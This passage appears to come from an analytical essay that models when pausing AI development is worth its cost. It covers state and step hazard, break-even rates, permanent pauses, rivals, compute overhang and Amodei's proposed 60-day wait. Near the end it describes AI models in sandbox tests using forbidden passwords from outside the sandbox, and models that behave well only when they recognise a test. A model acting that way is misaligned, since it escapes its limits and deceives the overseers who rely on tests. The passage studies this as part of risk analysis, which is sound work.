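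Gan models the danger that builds up during a wait directly, by applying the distinction between state and step risk to AI itself. State risk comes from the systems already in use, and step risk comes from training a stronger one. In the launch models, all AI risk comes from a single step. In Gan's model, a pause stops the steps, but the state risk continues.

### What a month's delay is worth

Suppose a lab stops improving its systems for a while, continues its safety research, and then resumes exactly the path it would have followed. What the researchers learn during the pause makes the current system and all later ones safer. Write H for the total hazard still ahead if the lab doesn't pause, s for the rate at which research reduces it each month, and w for the monthly hazard from the current system. In Gan's model, a month's delay lowers the overall risk if

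s × H > w

The left side is the protection gained for later systems, and the right side is the exposure added now.

In a longer pause, the exposure grows more slowly than the length of the pause, because research also makes the current system safer. Over T months it comes to

w × (1 − e^(−sT)) / s

while the hazard ahead falls by a share 1 − e^(−sT).

Gan's numerical scenario covers the 18 months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at nearly every cognitive task. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. At the start, H is 1.386 (a 75% chance of catastrophe), w is 0.00235 and s is 0.0861. A 12-month pause at that point works out as follows:

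- The exposure during the pause is 0.00235 × 7.48, or 0.018.
- The hazard ahead falls by 64%, from 1.386 to 0.493.
- The new total is 0.511, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.511), or 40%.

Gan chose s to reproduce the 40% figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the result is not evidence that a pause would work this well.

The condition can also be written in terms of launch risk. If P is 1 − e^(−H), research lowers P by (1 − P) × s × H a month. Multiplying both sides of Gan's condition by 1 − P then gives

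−P′ > w(1 − P)

which is Binder's condition with the hazard from existing AI in place of the background risk. The two hazards simply add up. If existing AI had a 1% chance of killing everyone each year, the break-even rate at a launch risk of 20% would rise by 0.8 percentage points. For people now alive, with real death rates, it would go from 0.54 to 1.34 points a year.

The next table applies this condition at four dates in Gan's scenario. It gives monthly rates because events in the scenario happen so quickly.

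| Start of the pause | Hazard from existing AI (a month) | Break-even rate (points a month) | Fall in later risk from research (points a month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 0.2% | 0.06 | 3.0 |
| Month 12 | 1.8% | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Month 15 | 5.1% | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Month 17 | 18% | 9.4 | 2.9 |

Research lowers the later risk by about 3 percentage points a month throughout, but the break-even rate rises more than a hundredfold because the systems in use become much more dangerous. Waiting stops being worthwhile just before month 16. If no catastrophe has happened by month 17, the chance of one is 48% if development continues at full speed and 80% if it pauses for 12 months first.

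This seems to contradict Bostrom's advice to hurry towards the capability and pause at the end. Part of the disagreement is that Bostrom expects safety research to go much faster once the finished system exists, whereas the table is based on constant productivity. But even when Gan assumes that productivity triples over the 18 months, the best time to start a year-long pause is still the beginning. The best start moves to about month 9 only if half of what researchers learn early also becomes useless for the final system.

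The larger disagreement is about containment. In Bostrom's model, the finished system does no harm while researchers study it, so w is close to zero and a late pause adds little danger. In Gan's model, the most capable system remains dangerous throughout the pause, and the lab cannot withdraw it. Real developers could take a system out of service or run it only under close guard. A late pause is therefore much safer if they can do this reliably, which they would want to confirm beforehand.

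### A pause without safety research

If research produces no knowledge, s is zero and a pause of T months adds w × T to the total hazard. The lab spends longer with its current system and still has to take the same steps afterwards, with systems that are no safer. At the start of Gan's scenario, a wasted year would raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to just under 76%. At month 17, it would raise the remaining chance of catastrophe from 48% to 94%.

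How fast knowledge grows therefore depends heavily on how the lab uses its computing power. In the scenario, moving the capability researchers' share to safety makes knowledge grow 2.16 times as fast as usual. If all the computing power goes to customers, knowledge still grows at half the usual speed, because the lab learns from watching its systems in use. A law that only stopped large training runs could produce either result.

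Slowing development without stopping it has the same problem. If safety research achieves nothing, a permanent limit on the lab's capability research leaves the step hazard unchanged and makes the lab spend longer at every level of capability. The total risk therefore rises, and Gan shows that it also rises when safety research achieves only a little.

An exception arises if the lab's computing power keeps growing during the pause, because the lab then passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster once work resumes. In Gan's scenario, a useless 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total hazard while the lab waits but removes 0.201 afterwards. From about month 13 onwards, the extra exposure is larger than the reduction. This result assumes that the steps are no more dangerous when the lab takes them quickly, which many people who worry about pauses would deny.

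### Does slowing down prolong the danger?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the broadest argument that delay can increase risk, covering technology as a whole. In the paper's simplest model, the yearly hazard of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. Humanity passes through each level of technology once, so the total risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all the levels.

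Suppose humanity must pass through a stage of technology that carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophe each year. If this takes 20 years, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5%. At half the speed it takes 40 years, and the chance is 18%. If progress stopped altogether during this stage, catastrophe would eventually be certain, even if the annual risk were small. The economists imagine a setback that returned the world to 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

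They add that richer societies should be willing to give up more consumption for safety. If governments act on this, the hazard first rises with technology and then falls, and faster growth brings the safer period sooner. In their numerical example, the hazard is 0.1% a year and rising, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ahead ten years raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, or 0.07 points for each year skipped.

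That is close to the 0.08 points a year that Binder's model gives for a background risk of 0.1%. So even if a pause in AI delayed all other technology equally, safety research that lowered the launch risk by a tenth of a point a year would make up for the delay. The argument is a reason to set the break-even rate above zero, but not very high for hazards of this size.

It also depends on several assumptions:

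- *The world eventually becomes safe.* If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed and hurrying achieves nothing in the long run.
- *All technologies speed up or slow down together.* Delaying a dangerous technology while protective ones continue can lower the risk.
- *The danger comes from the level of technology.* If it comes from the steps, going faster may not help and may do harm.
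- *Policy responds sensibly to risk.* The conclusion about richer societies needs governments that weigh safety against consumption roughly as they should.

A pause in AI most clearly breaks the second assumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective policies improve as time passes, regardless of what happens to other technology. Humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving if the dangerous technologies grow with the square root of time, and no chance if they grow at least in proportion to time. Safety research during a pause resembles those protective policies because it continues while capability stands still.

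The two economists model the hazard from steps as rising with the speed of progress raised to a power, zeta. When zeta is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the time spent exposed to it, so the total risk is the same. Jones's models of risky technology work this way. When zeta is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. Unless policy also responds, speeding up lowers the total risk only when zeta is below 1.

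They find that under ideal policy, speeding up can also lower the risk at higher values of zeta, because a government facing several dangerous experiments at once has more reason to pay for protection. They acknowledge that this works best when one precaution covers many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects against every laboratory in a region, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Protecting against AI risk probably involves both kinds of precaution, and nobody knows the value of zeta for AI.

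In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that rate stays above zero as long as existing technology carries any risk. This is a good argument against stopping technological progress permanently, but a much weaker one against stopping one technology for a few years while people work on making it safe.

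The argument does apply to dangers that superintelligence might remove. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives Ord's estimates for the century as 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers, and 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers. Spread evenly, they come to about 0.09% a year. Launching superintelligence a year earlier would avoid a year of this risk, a gain of 0.07 percentage points at a launch risk of 20%. McAleese replies that hurrying also gives up a year of alignment research, which could cancel or outweigh the gain. Governments could instead delay both superintelligence and the dangerous biology, which would give AI safety research more time without adding to the other risks.

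### If a pause becomes permanent

A pause might also never end. Write k for the yearly chance that this happens. (The letter stood for the weight on future generations earlier, but the two have nothing to do with each other.) On an impersonal view that treats permanent abandonment as a near-total loss, it is as bad as extinction during the wait. It therefore enters the condition in the same way as the background hazard h in Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*:

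−P′ > (h + k)(1 − P)

The threshold rises by k(1 − P). With k at 1% and a launch risk of 20%, that adds 0.8 points a year.

People now alive would also lose most of what a launch could give them, but they would keep their ordinary 40 years or so. For them, the same k adds 0.77 points. The table gives the break-even rates at a launch risk of 20%.

| Basis | No chance of permanence | k = 0.1% a year | k = 1% a year |
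|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonal, h = 0.01% | 0.008 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Impersonal, h = 0.1% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.88 |
| Impersonal, h = 1% | 0.8 | 0.88 | 1.6 |
| People now alive, real death rates | 0.54 | 0.62 | 1.31 |

For someone who cares about future generations and thinks the background risk is low, k can matter more than everything else in the calculation. In the first row, a 1% chance of permanence raises the threshold a hundredfold and removes most of the difference between that view and the person-affecting one.

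"Permanent" means something slightly different under each view, though. A 100-year pause is permanent for nearly everyone now alive, but for future generations it is only a delay, which reduces their prospects by about a tenth if the background risk is 0.1% a year. A reader who thinks a century-long pause is quite likely but an endless one very unlikely should therefore use a much higher k in the last row than in the others.

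Permanent abandonment might also be less than a total loss. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in a given year. A civilisation that dealt with its own dangerous technologies could therefore last a very long time without superintelligence. If abandonment kept half the value of a successful launch, a k of 1% would add only 0.3 points at a launch risk of 20%. If it kept more than 80%, never launching would be better than launching at that risk, and the chance of permanence would be a reason to pause. Someone who thinks that humanity's future depends on settling other galaxies, and that this requires superintelligence, will think abandonment keeps almost none of the value.

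#### How likely is it?

Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium could become permanent without anyone formally declaring it so. One reason is the temptation to keep postponing a frightening launch. Another is that politicians would find it hard to end a pause won by making superintelligence itself shameful. A strict international ban would stop development everywhere, so no country would face pressure from a competitor to restart. A pause could also last for decades if developers had to prove their systems safe before it ended.

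Yudkowsky and Soares, however, write in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that they would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. This is decent evidence of what campaigners for a ban intend, but weaker evidence of what a treaty organisation would do 40 years later.

Competition is probably the better reason to expect pauses to end. A successful superintelligence would be worth so much that some company or government would nearly always want to restart development. Bostrom thinks pressure from rivals would probably prevent endless delay, except where one actor dominates or an international body has wide discretion over timing.

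A single value of k for all pauses therefore makes little sense. If the leading developer pauses only for as long as its lead lasts, k is close to zero. If the US and China suspended large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors, the pause would be somewhat more likely to become permanent. A worldwide ban with no end date carries the most risk, and 1% a year does not seem too high for it, though no one has a good way to estimate it.

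Some of this risk may also come from starting a pause and depend little on its length. Suppose any pause has a 5% chance of becoming permanent. If the launch risk is 20%, a pause then has to lower it by about 4 percentage points in total to be worthwhile, whether it is meant to last six months or six years. That would favour one long pause over several short ones.

A small chance that a pause becomes permanent matters most when the safety gain is also small. Lukas Gloor, in *AI pause can be the best course of action*, argues that a five-year pause would clearly be good if it reduced the risk from 5% to 4%. That is right on an impersonal view with a background risk of 0.1% a year, but the gain disappears if the pause has more than about a 0.5% chance of never ending. Gloor accepts that there would be legitimate reason for doubt if AI development would be hard to restart or a rival country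 would get closer to the technology, and he wants people to judge the best pause that advocates could realistically get.

### Rivals and stored-up computing power

Permanence raises the threshold, whereas rivals and unused computing power reduce the fall in launch risk that a pause delivers. The figure to compare with the break-even rate is therefore the net fall:

fall from safety research − rise from rivals − rise from faster development afterwards

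For example, suppose the leading developer's launch risk is 20%, and research lowers it by 3 points a year. Each year of pause also adds a 10% chance that a less careful rival launches first, at a risk of 40%. The rival adds 0.1 × (40 − 20), or 2 points of risk a year, so the net fall is 1 point a year. That exceeds the break-even rate of 0.54 points for people now alive, but not the rate of 1.31 points that applies if k is 1%.

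How soon this matters depends on how far ahead the leading country is. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leader is four to eight months ahead, and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. On those figures, the leader could pause for a few months and stay ahead, but would need the rival's agreement to pause for two years.

The danger also depends on how many firms compete. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that above a threshold number of firms, each one races even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for it. Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but it can make the result more or less dangerous, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below that threshold. A regulator might therefore lower the risk without a pause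 by allowing fewer firms to compete.

Stored-up computing power, usually called an overhang, becomes a danger when a pause ends. If chips and algorithms keep improving while training stops, developers can make several years' worth of progress very quickly once they restart, and the world will have had no chance to get used to the systems in between. In the extreme case Bostrom mentions, the pause lasts until people can run a dangerous system on ordinary consumer hardware, where no government could control it.

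In Gan's scenario, computing power quadruples in a year, so a lab that paused for a year would restart at about twice its old speed. If zeta is 1, the steps are no riskier overall. If zeta is 2, they are twice as risky, and the year of safety research has to halve the risk just to return it to its level before the pause.

A regulator could prevent most of this by limiting the restart. After a one-year pause, the lab can follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of a half, leaving the rest for safety research or customers. The limit would have to stay in force after the pause, when every developer would have a large stock of unused chips and a year of lost time to make up.

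## Estimates of the actual fall in risk

Nobody has measured how fast launch risk is falling. The available figures are guesses by people who study the problem, or results from models fitted to such guesses. They put the annual fall at anywhere from about an eighth of the remaining risk to nearly two-thirds. At a launch risk of 5%, whether a year's wait is worthwhile can depend on where in that range the true rate lies.

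### Halving the risk in five years

Greenblatt thinks that a well-timed five-year pause could halve the risk. If the risk fell by the same proportion each year, it would fall by about 13% a year, or at a continuous rate r of ln(2)/5 = 0.139. From a launch risk of 20%, the risk would at first fall by 2.8 percentage points a year. That is faster than the break-even rate in Bostrom's basic model (1.93) and much faster than the one based on real death rates (0.54). From a launch risk of 5%, it would at first fall by only 0.7 points a year, which is slightly faster than the break-even rate based on real death rates (0.65) but much slower than the basic model's (2.30).

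Risk falls more slowly as it shrinks, so a five-year pause may not be worthwhile overall even if its first months are. The table compares launching now with launching in five years at half the risk.

| Way of counting | Lowest launch risk at which the pause is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| People now alive, basic model | 20.4% |
| People now alive, real death rates | about 7% |
| Impersonal, background risk of 1% a year | 9% |
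| Impersonal, background risk of 0.1% a year | 1% |

Someone who agrees with Greenblatt, puts the launch risk at 5% and counts only people now alive should therefore reject the five-year pause. With real death rates, the best wait would be about five months. But if they also cared about future generations and thought the background risk was low, the same guess would easily justify the full five-year pause.

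### A year or two, or many years

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI capabilities should advance more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote his claim that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

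"Greatly" is vague, but at a launch risk of 20% the reduction wouldn't have to be large. A two-year wait is worthwhile if it brings the risk below 16.0% in the basic model, or below about 18.9% with real death rates. At a launch risk of 5%, the reduction has to be proportionally much larger. Two years of research would have to bring the risk below 0.3% in the basic model, or below about 3.7% with real death rates.

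The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down for a year or two is far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that making the risk very small would take many years. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. He thinks they need much more time than the US lead over China allows, so he expects an international agreement to be necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. If negotiations failed, he would restart as slowly as the US could without losing to China.

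Amodei and the AI Futures Project could both be right about the size of the fall. If a two-year wait cut the risk from 50% to 30%, that would be a great reduction, many times what the basic model requires to justify the wait. But the remaining risk would not be very small, and the break-even rule would favour waiting longer if the risk was still falling fast enough. The two sides disagree more clearly about what to do, because Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

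In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also thinks the chance of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll. If so, how much an extra year reduces the risk depends on how developers use it. A company that used the year mainly to make its products cheaper would reduce the risk less than one that used it to inspect its models.

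Carlsmith similarly distinguishes three abilities that safe development of advanced AI depends on: building each new level of capability safely, judging how risky a development is, and holding back when safety requires it. Developers need to hold back when their ability to build safely hasn't kept up with capabilities. But if they can't judge the risk well, they may not notice the gap or know how much a delay is helping.

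### A pause year by year

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives figures for pauses of different lengths. The model has a leading country and a rival six months behind. If both race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 80%, compared with 75% for the leader alone. In a mutual pause, both stop improving their systems but continue safety research.

The table shows what each further year of pause achieves if both countries comply. The last column, calculated from the model's equations, shows how much later the leader reaches the final level of capability.

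| Length of pause | Chance of catastrophe | Fall from the latest year of pause (points) | Total delay to the final capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | – | – |
| 12 months | 27% | 53 | 5 months |
| 24 months | 6.7% | 20 | 13 months |
| 36 months | 2.3% | 4.4 | 22 months |
| 48 months | 1.5% | 0.8 | 32 months |

A one-year pause delays the final capability by less than a year because computing power keeps growing during the pause, which speeds up development afterwards. The third year of pause delays it by about nine months and lowers the risk by 4.4 points. To justify a delay of that length, the risk must fall by about 1.7 points in the basic model and about half a point with real death rates, so the third year is worthwhile in both cases. The fourth year lowers the risk by only 0.8 points, which is more than the roughly 0.6 needed with real death rates but less than the roughly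 2 needed in the basic model.

The risks are higher if the takeoff (the period of rapid progress that the model covers) lasts 36 months instead of 18. The chance of catastrophe is then 87% with racing, 26.1% with a 24-month pause and 10.3% with a 36-month pause. The third year of the pause lowers the risk by nearly 16 points, so a slower takeoff makes a long pause more valuable. Most of the remaining 10.3% comes from the rival, whose safety research is half as productive as the leader's in the model. If the agreement makes the rival match the leader's safety research, the risk falls to 1.5%.

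These low figures depend on the strong assumption that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening. If the rival's development continues to completion and remains dangerous, a 24-month pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, compared with 99% for a race. That 20-point fall would still justify the pause, but the remaining risk would be far higher than 6.7%.

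The countries might not keep to the agreement long enough to reach the third year, either. As computing power grows, a country that secretly restarts can catch up faster. At the start of the pause, the rival would need 12 months to reach the leader's level, but after two years it would need fewer than six. Each side has less time to discover and answer a breach, so it needs more monitoring. In Gan's main example, after month 18.9 the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Matching safety research moves that point to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8. The payoffs behind these dates are illustrative, but the third year of safety research is clearly harder to obtain than the first.

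### Judgments behind the model

Gan fitted the speed of safety research to the AI Futures Project's figures of 75% and 40%, so the model can't show that a pause would work this well. The 40% was not originally an estimate for a pause. It was the Project's judgment about a policy in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it. To match it with a 12-month pause, a month of research at the usual level of effort has to remove 8.3% of all later hazard, or about 64% in a year. (The 12-month mutual pause ends at 27% rather than 40% mainly because the countries also move computing power from capability research to safety.)

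Other estimates of the risk at full speed are much lower. Gan cites forecasters who gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. In the companion paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the lower case starts from 25%, and the same regulation reduces the risk to 10%. The regulation cuts the hazard by the same proportion as before, but the risk falls by 15 percentage points instead of 35.

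The next table applies that cut to other starting risks and compares it with Greenblatt's guess. The last two columns show how far risk must fall to justify a one-year wait.

| Launch risk now | Fall in a year, Greenblatt | Fall in a year, Gan's fitted speed | Needed in the basic model | Needed with real death rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 2.6 | 12 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
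| 50% | 6.5 | 27 | 1.2 | 0.3 |

At 20% or 50%, a year's wait is worthwhile at either speed. At 5%, it is worthwhile at the fitted speed but not at Greenblatt's, although with real death rates his figure is only slightly too low to justify the wait.

Some of the fall in risk may not require any delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) considers moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff. This would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower, without delaying any new capability. Customers would lose the equivalent of about two months of service. Because no cure would arrive later, the break-even rate doesn't apply to this part of the fall. A planner should therefore credit a pause only with the reduction in risk that such a transfer couldn't achieve.

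#### When nobody knows how productive research is

Gan writes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard. The regulator in the model therefore can't rely on the fitted speed and has to decide on the lowest research productivity it can't rule out. It can guarantee its ceiling on monthly hazard and its deadline only if a rule meets both at that productivity and any higher one.

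The scenario caps the hazard at about 0.05 a month. Without any safety research, operating the final system would carry about 57 times that hazard, so researchers would have to halve the hazard nearly six times to reach the cap. At the fitted productivity, with all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30. If research might be less than 57% (17.2 divided by 30) as productive as the fitted value, no rule can guarantee meeting both the cap and the deadline.

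One rule works as long as the productivity of safety research is at least 69% of the fitted value. Under this rule, the lab spends a year only on safety research, then follows its original development path and puts all its spare computing power into safety. Customers lose 13% of the value of their services over five years. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, it could use a version in which customers lose only 4.1%. Each version leaves about an 8% chance of catastrophe at the lowest productivity it allows for. Better evidence about safety research would therefore be worth about 9% of the value of five years of AI services in this scenario, without counting any lives.

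Greenblatt's guess implies only about a seventh of the fitted speed. If that applied here, the regulator would have to give up either the ceiling or the deadline. Even at a quarter of the fitted productivity, slowing development enough to stay under the ceiling causes a delay of 52 months, and the deadline allows only 12.

### A 60-day wait before using each new model

Amodei has also proposed a restriction much smaller than a pause. For 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to make future models more capable. A government agency could later lengthen the wait. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version.

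Gould and Bostock tested the idea in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, where a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are fairly short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland similarly estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, although he stresses that these are medians of wide distributions. He also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

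With a launch risk of 50%, the basic model's break-even rate is 1.18 points a year. A delay of 126 days is about a third of a year, so it has to lower the risk by

1.18 × 126/365 ≈ 0.4 percentage points.

The table gives the falls needed at other launch risks.

| Launch risk now | 126 days, basic model | 126 days, real death rates | 37 days, basic model | 37 days, real death rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
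| 5% | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

If risk falls at the speed Greenblatt estimates, a 126-day delay would lower a 50% risk by 2.3 percentage points and a 20% risk by 0.9, so the 60-day rule is worthwhile in both cases. A 5% risk would fall by 0.23 points, which is just about enough to break even at real death rates.

The rule might do better than an ordinary delay of the same length. Anthropic's promise covers only research aimed at improving capabilities, so safety researchers could start using a new model at once, two months before it sped up the development of its successor. That should shift some progress from capabilities to safety, though nobody seems to have estimated how much.

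Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is dismayed that the promised wait is only 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog, but now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50. The wait is tiny, as he says, but if 37 days of delay lower the risk by more than the amounts in the table, that is a reason to accept them and then ask for more.

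Gould and Bostock conclude that the current proposals would not gain the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait before each model, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months. The required wait is probably longer, because each day of waiting adds 2.6 days of delay under the 14-day rule but only 2.1 under the 60-day rule.

A pause can also delay dangerous capabilities by much less than its own length. Lifland estimates that postponing one large training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay them by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Such a short delay would cause few deaths, but it would also give safety researchers hardly any extra time.

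### What could measure safety progress?

One possible measure of the fall in risk is the rate at which AI models misbehave in safety tests. Suppose a company runs its models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, and counts how often they use files or passwords from outside it. One model does so in 40% of the tests, and its successor in 4%.

These figures measure how often each model used a forbidden password in a test, and nobody knows how often that sort of behaviour would lead to a catastrophe. The 36-point drop from one model to the other is therefore not an estimate of the fall in catastrophic risk. If that risk had fallen by 36 points, almost any wait for the next model would be worthwhile.

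The table shows how much the fall from 40% to 4% would matter if AI systems carried out ten million tasks like those in the test and a small share of the violations ended in catastrophe.

| Violations that cause a catastrophe | Catastrophe risk at 40% | Catastrophe risk at 4% | Fall in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | almost 0 |
| 1 in a million | 98% | 33% | 65 |
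| 1 in a billion | 0.40% | 0.04% | 0.36 |

The same test results could mean almost no fall in risk or a fall of 65 percentage points, depending on a number the test doesn't measure. In the last row, risk falls by about 90%, the same proportion as violations. So if catastrophes are rare and come from the behaviour being tested, a failure rate could be used to estimate r. Converting that estimate to percentage points would still require an estimate of the launch risk.

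The newer model might also behave better in tests only because it recognises them. In the worst case, a model that would still break the rules 40% of the time in real work could have a failure rate of 4% in tests, if it recognised 90% of them and behaved well in those. Better training could equally explain the whole improvement, and the failure rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

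Safety methods that work on today's models might not work on a future superintelligence. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause near the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points if everything researchers learn remains useful. If half of that knowledge is no longer useful by the end of the takeoff, the reduction is only 44 points.

Researchers could test how well a safety method carries over by developing it on one model, applying it unchanged to a more capable one, and measuring how much of the improvement remains. The tests would have to look like real work so that the model couldn't easily recognise them. Repeating this over several generations of models would show whether safety methods usually keep working as capabilities grow, although the step to superintelligence might still be different.

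Another option is to ask the same independent assessors every year how likely a launch today would be to cause a catastrophe, and how likely a launch one year later would be to cause one. The difference between the two answers is the expected fall in risk, which can be compared with the break-even rate. A year later, their new answer to the first question would show whether they still believed their earlier forecast. Their answers would still be judgments, and new information about capabilities could change them as much as safety research does. But even assessors who disagree about whether the risk is 5% or 75% might agree on the percentage by which the last year of research had reduced it.
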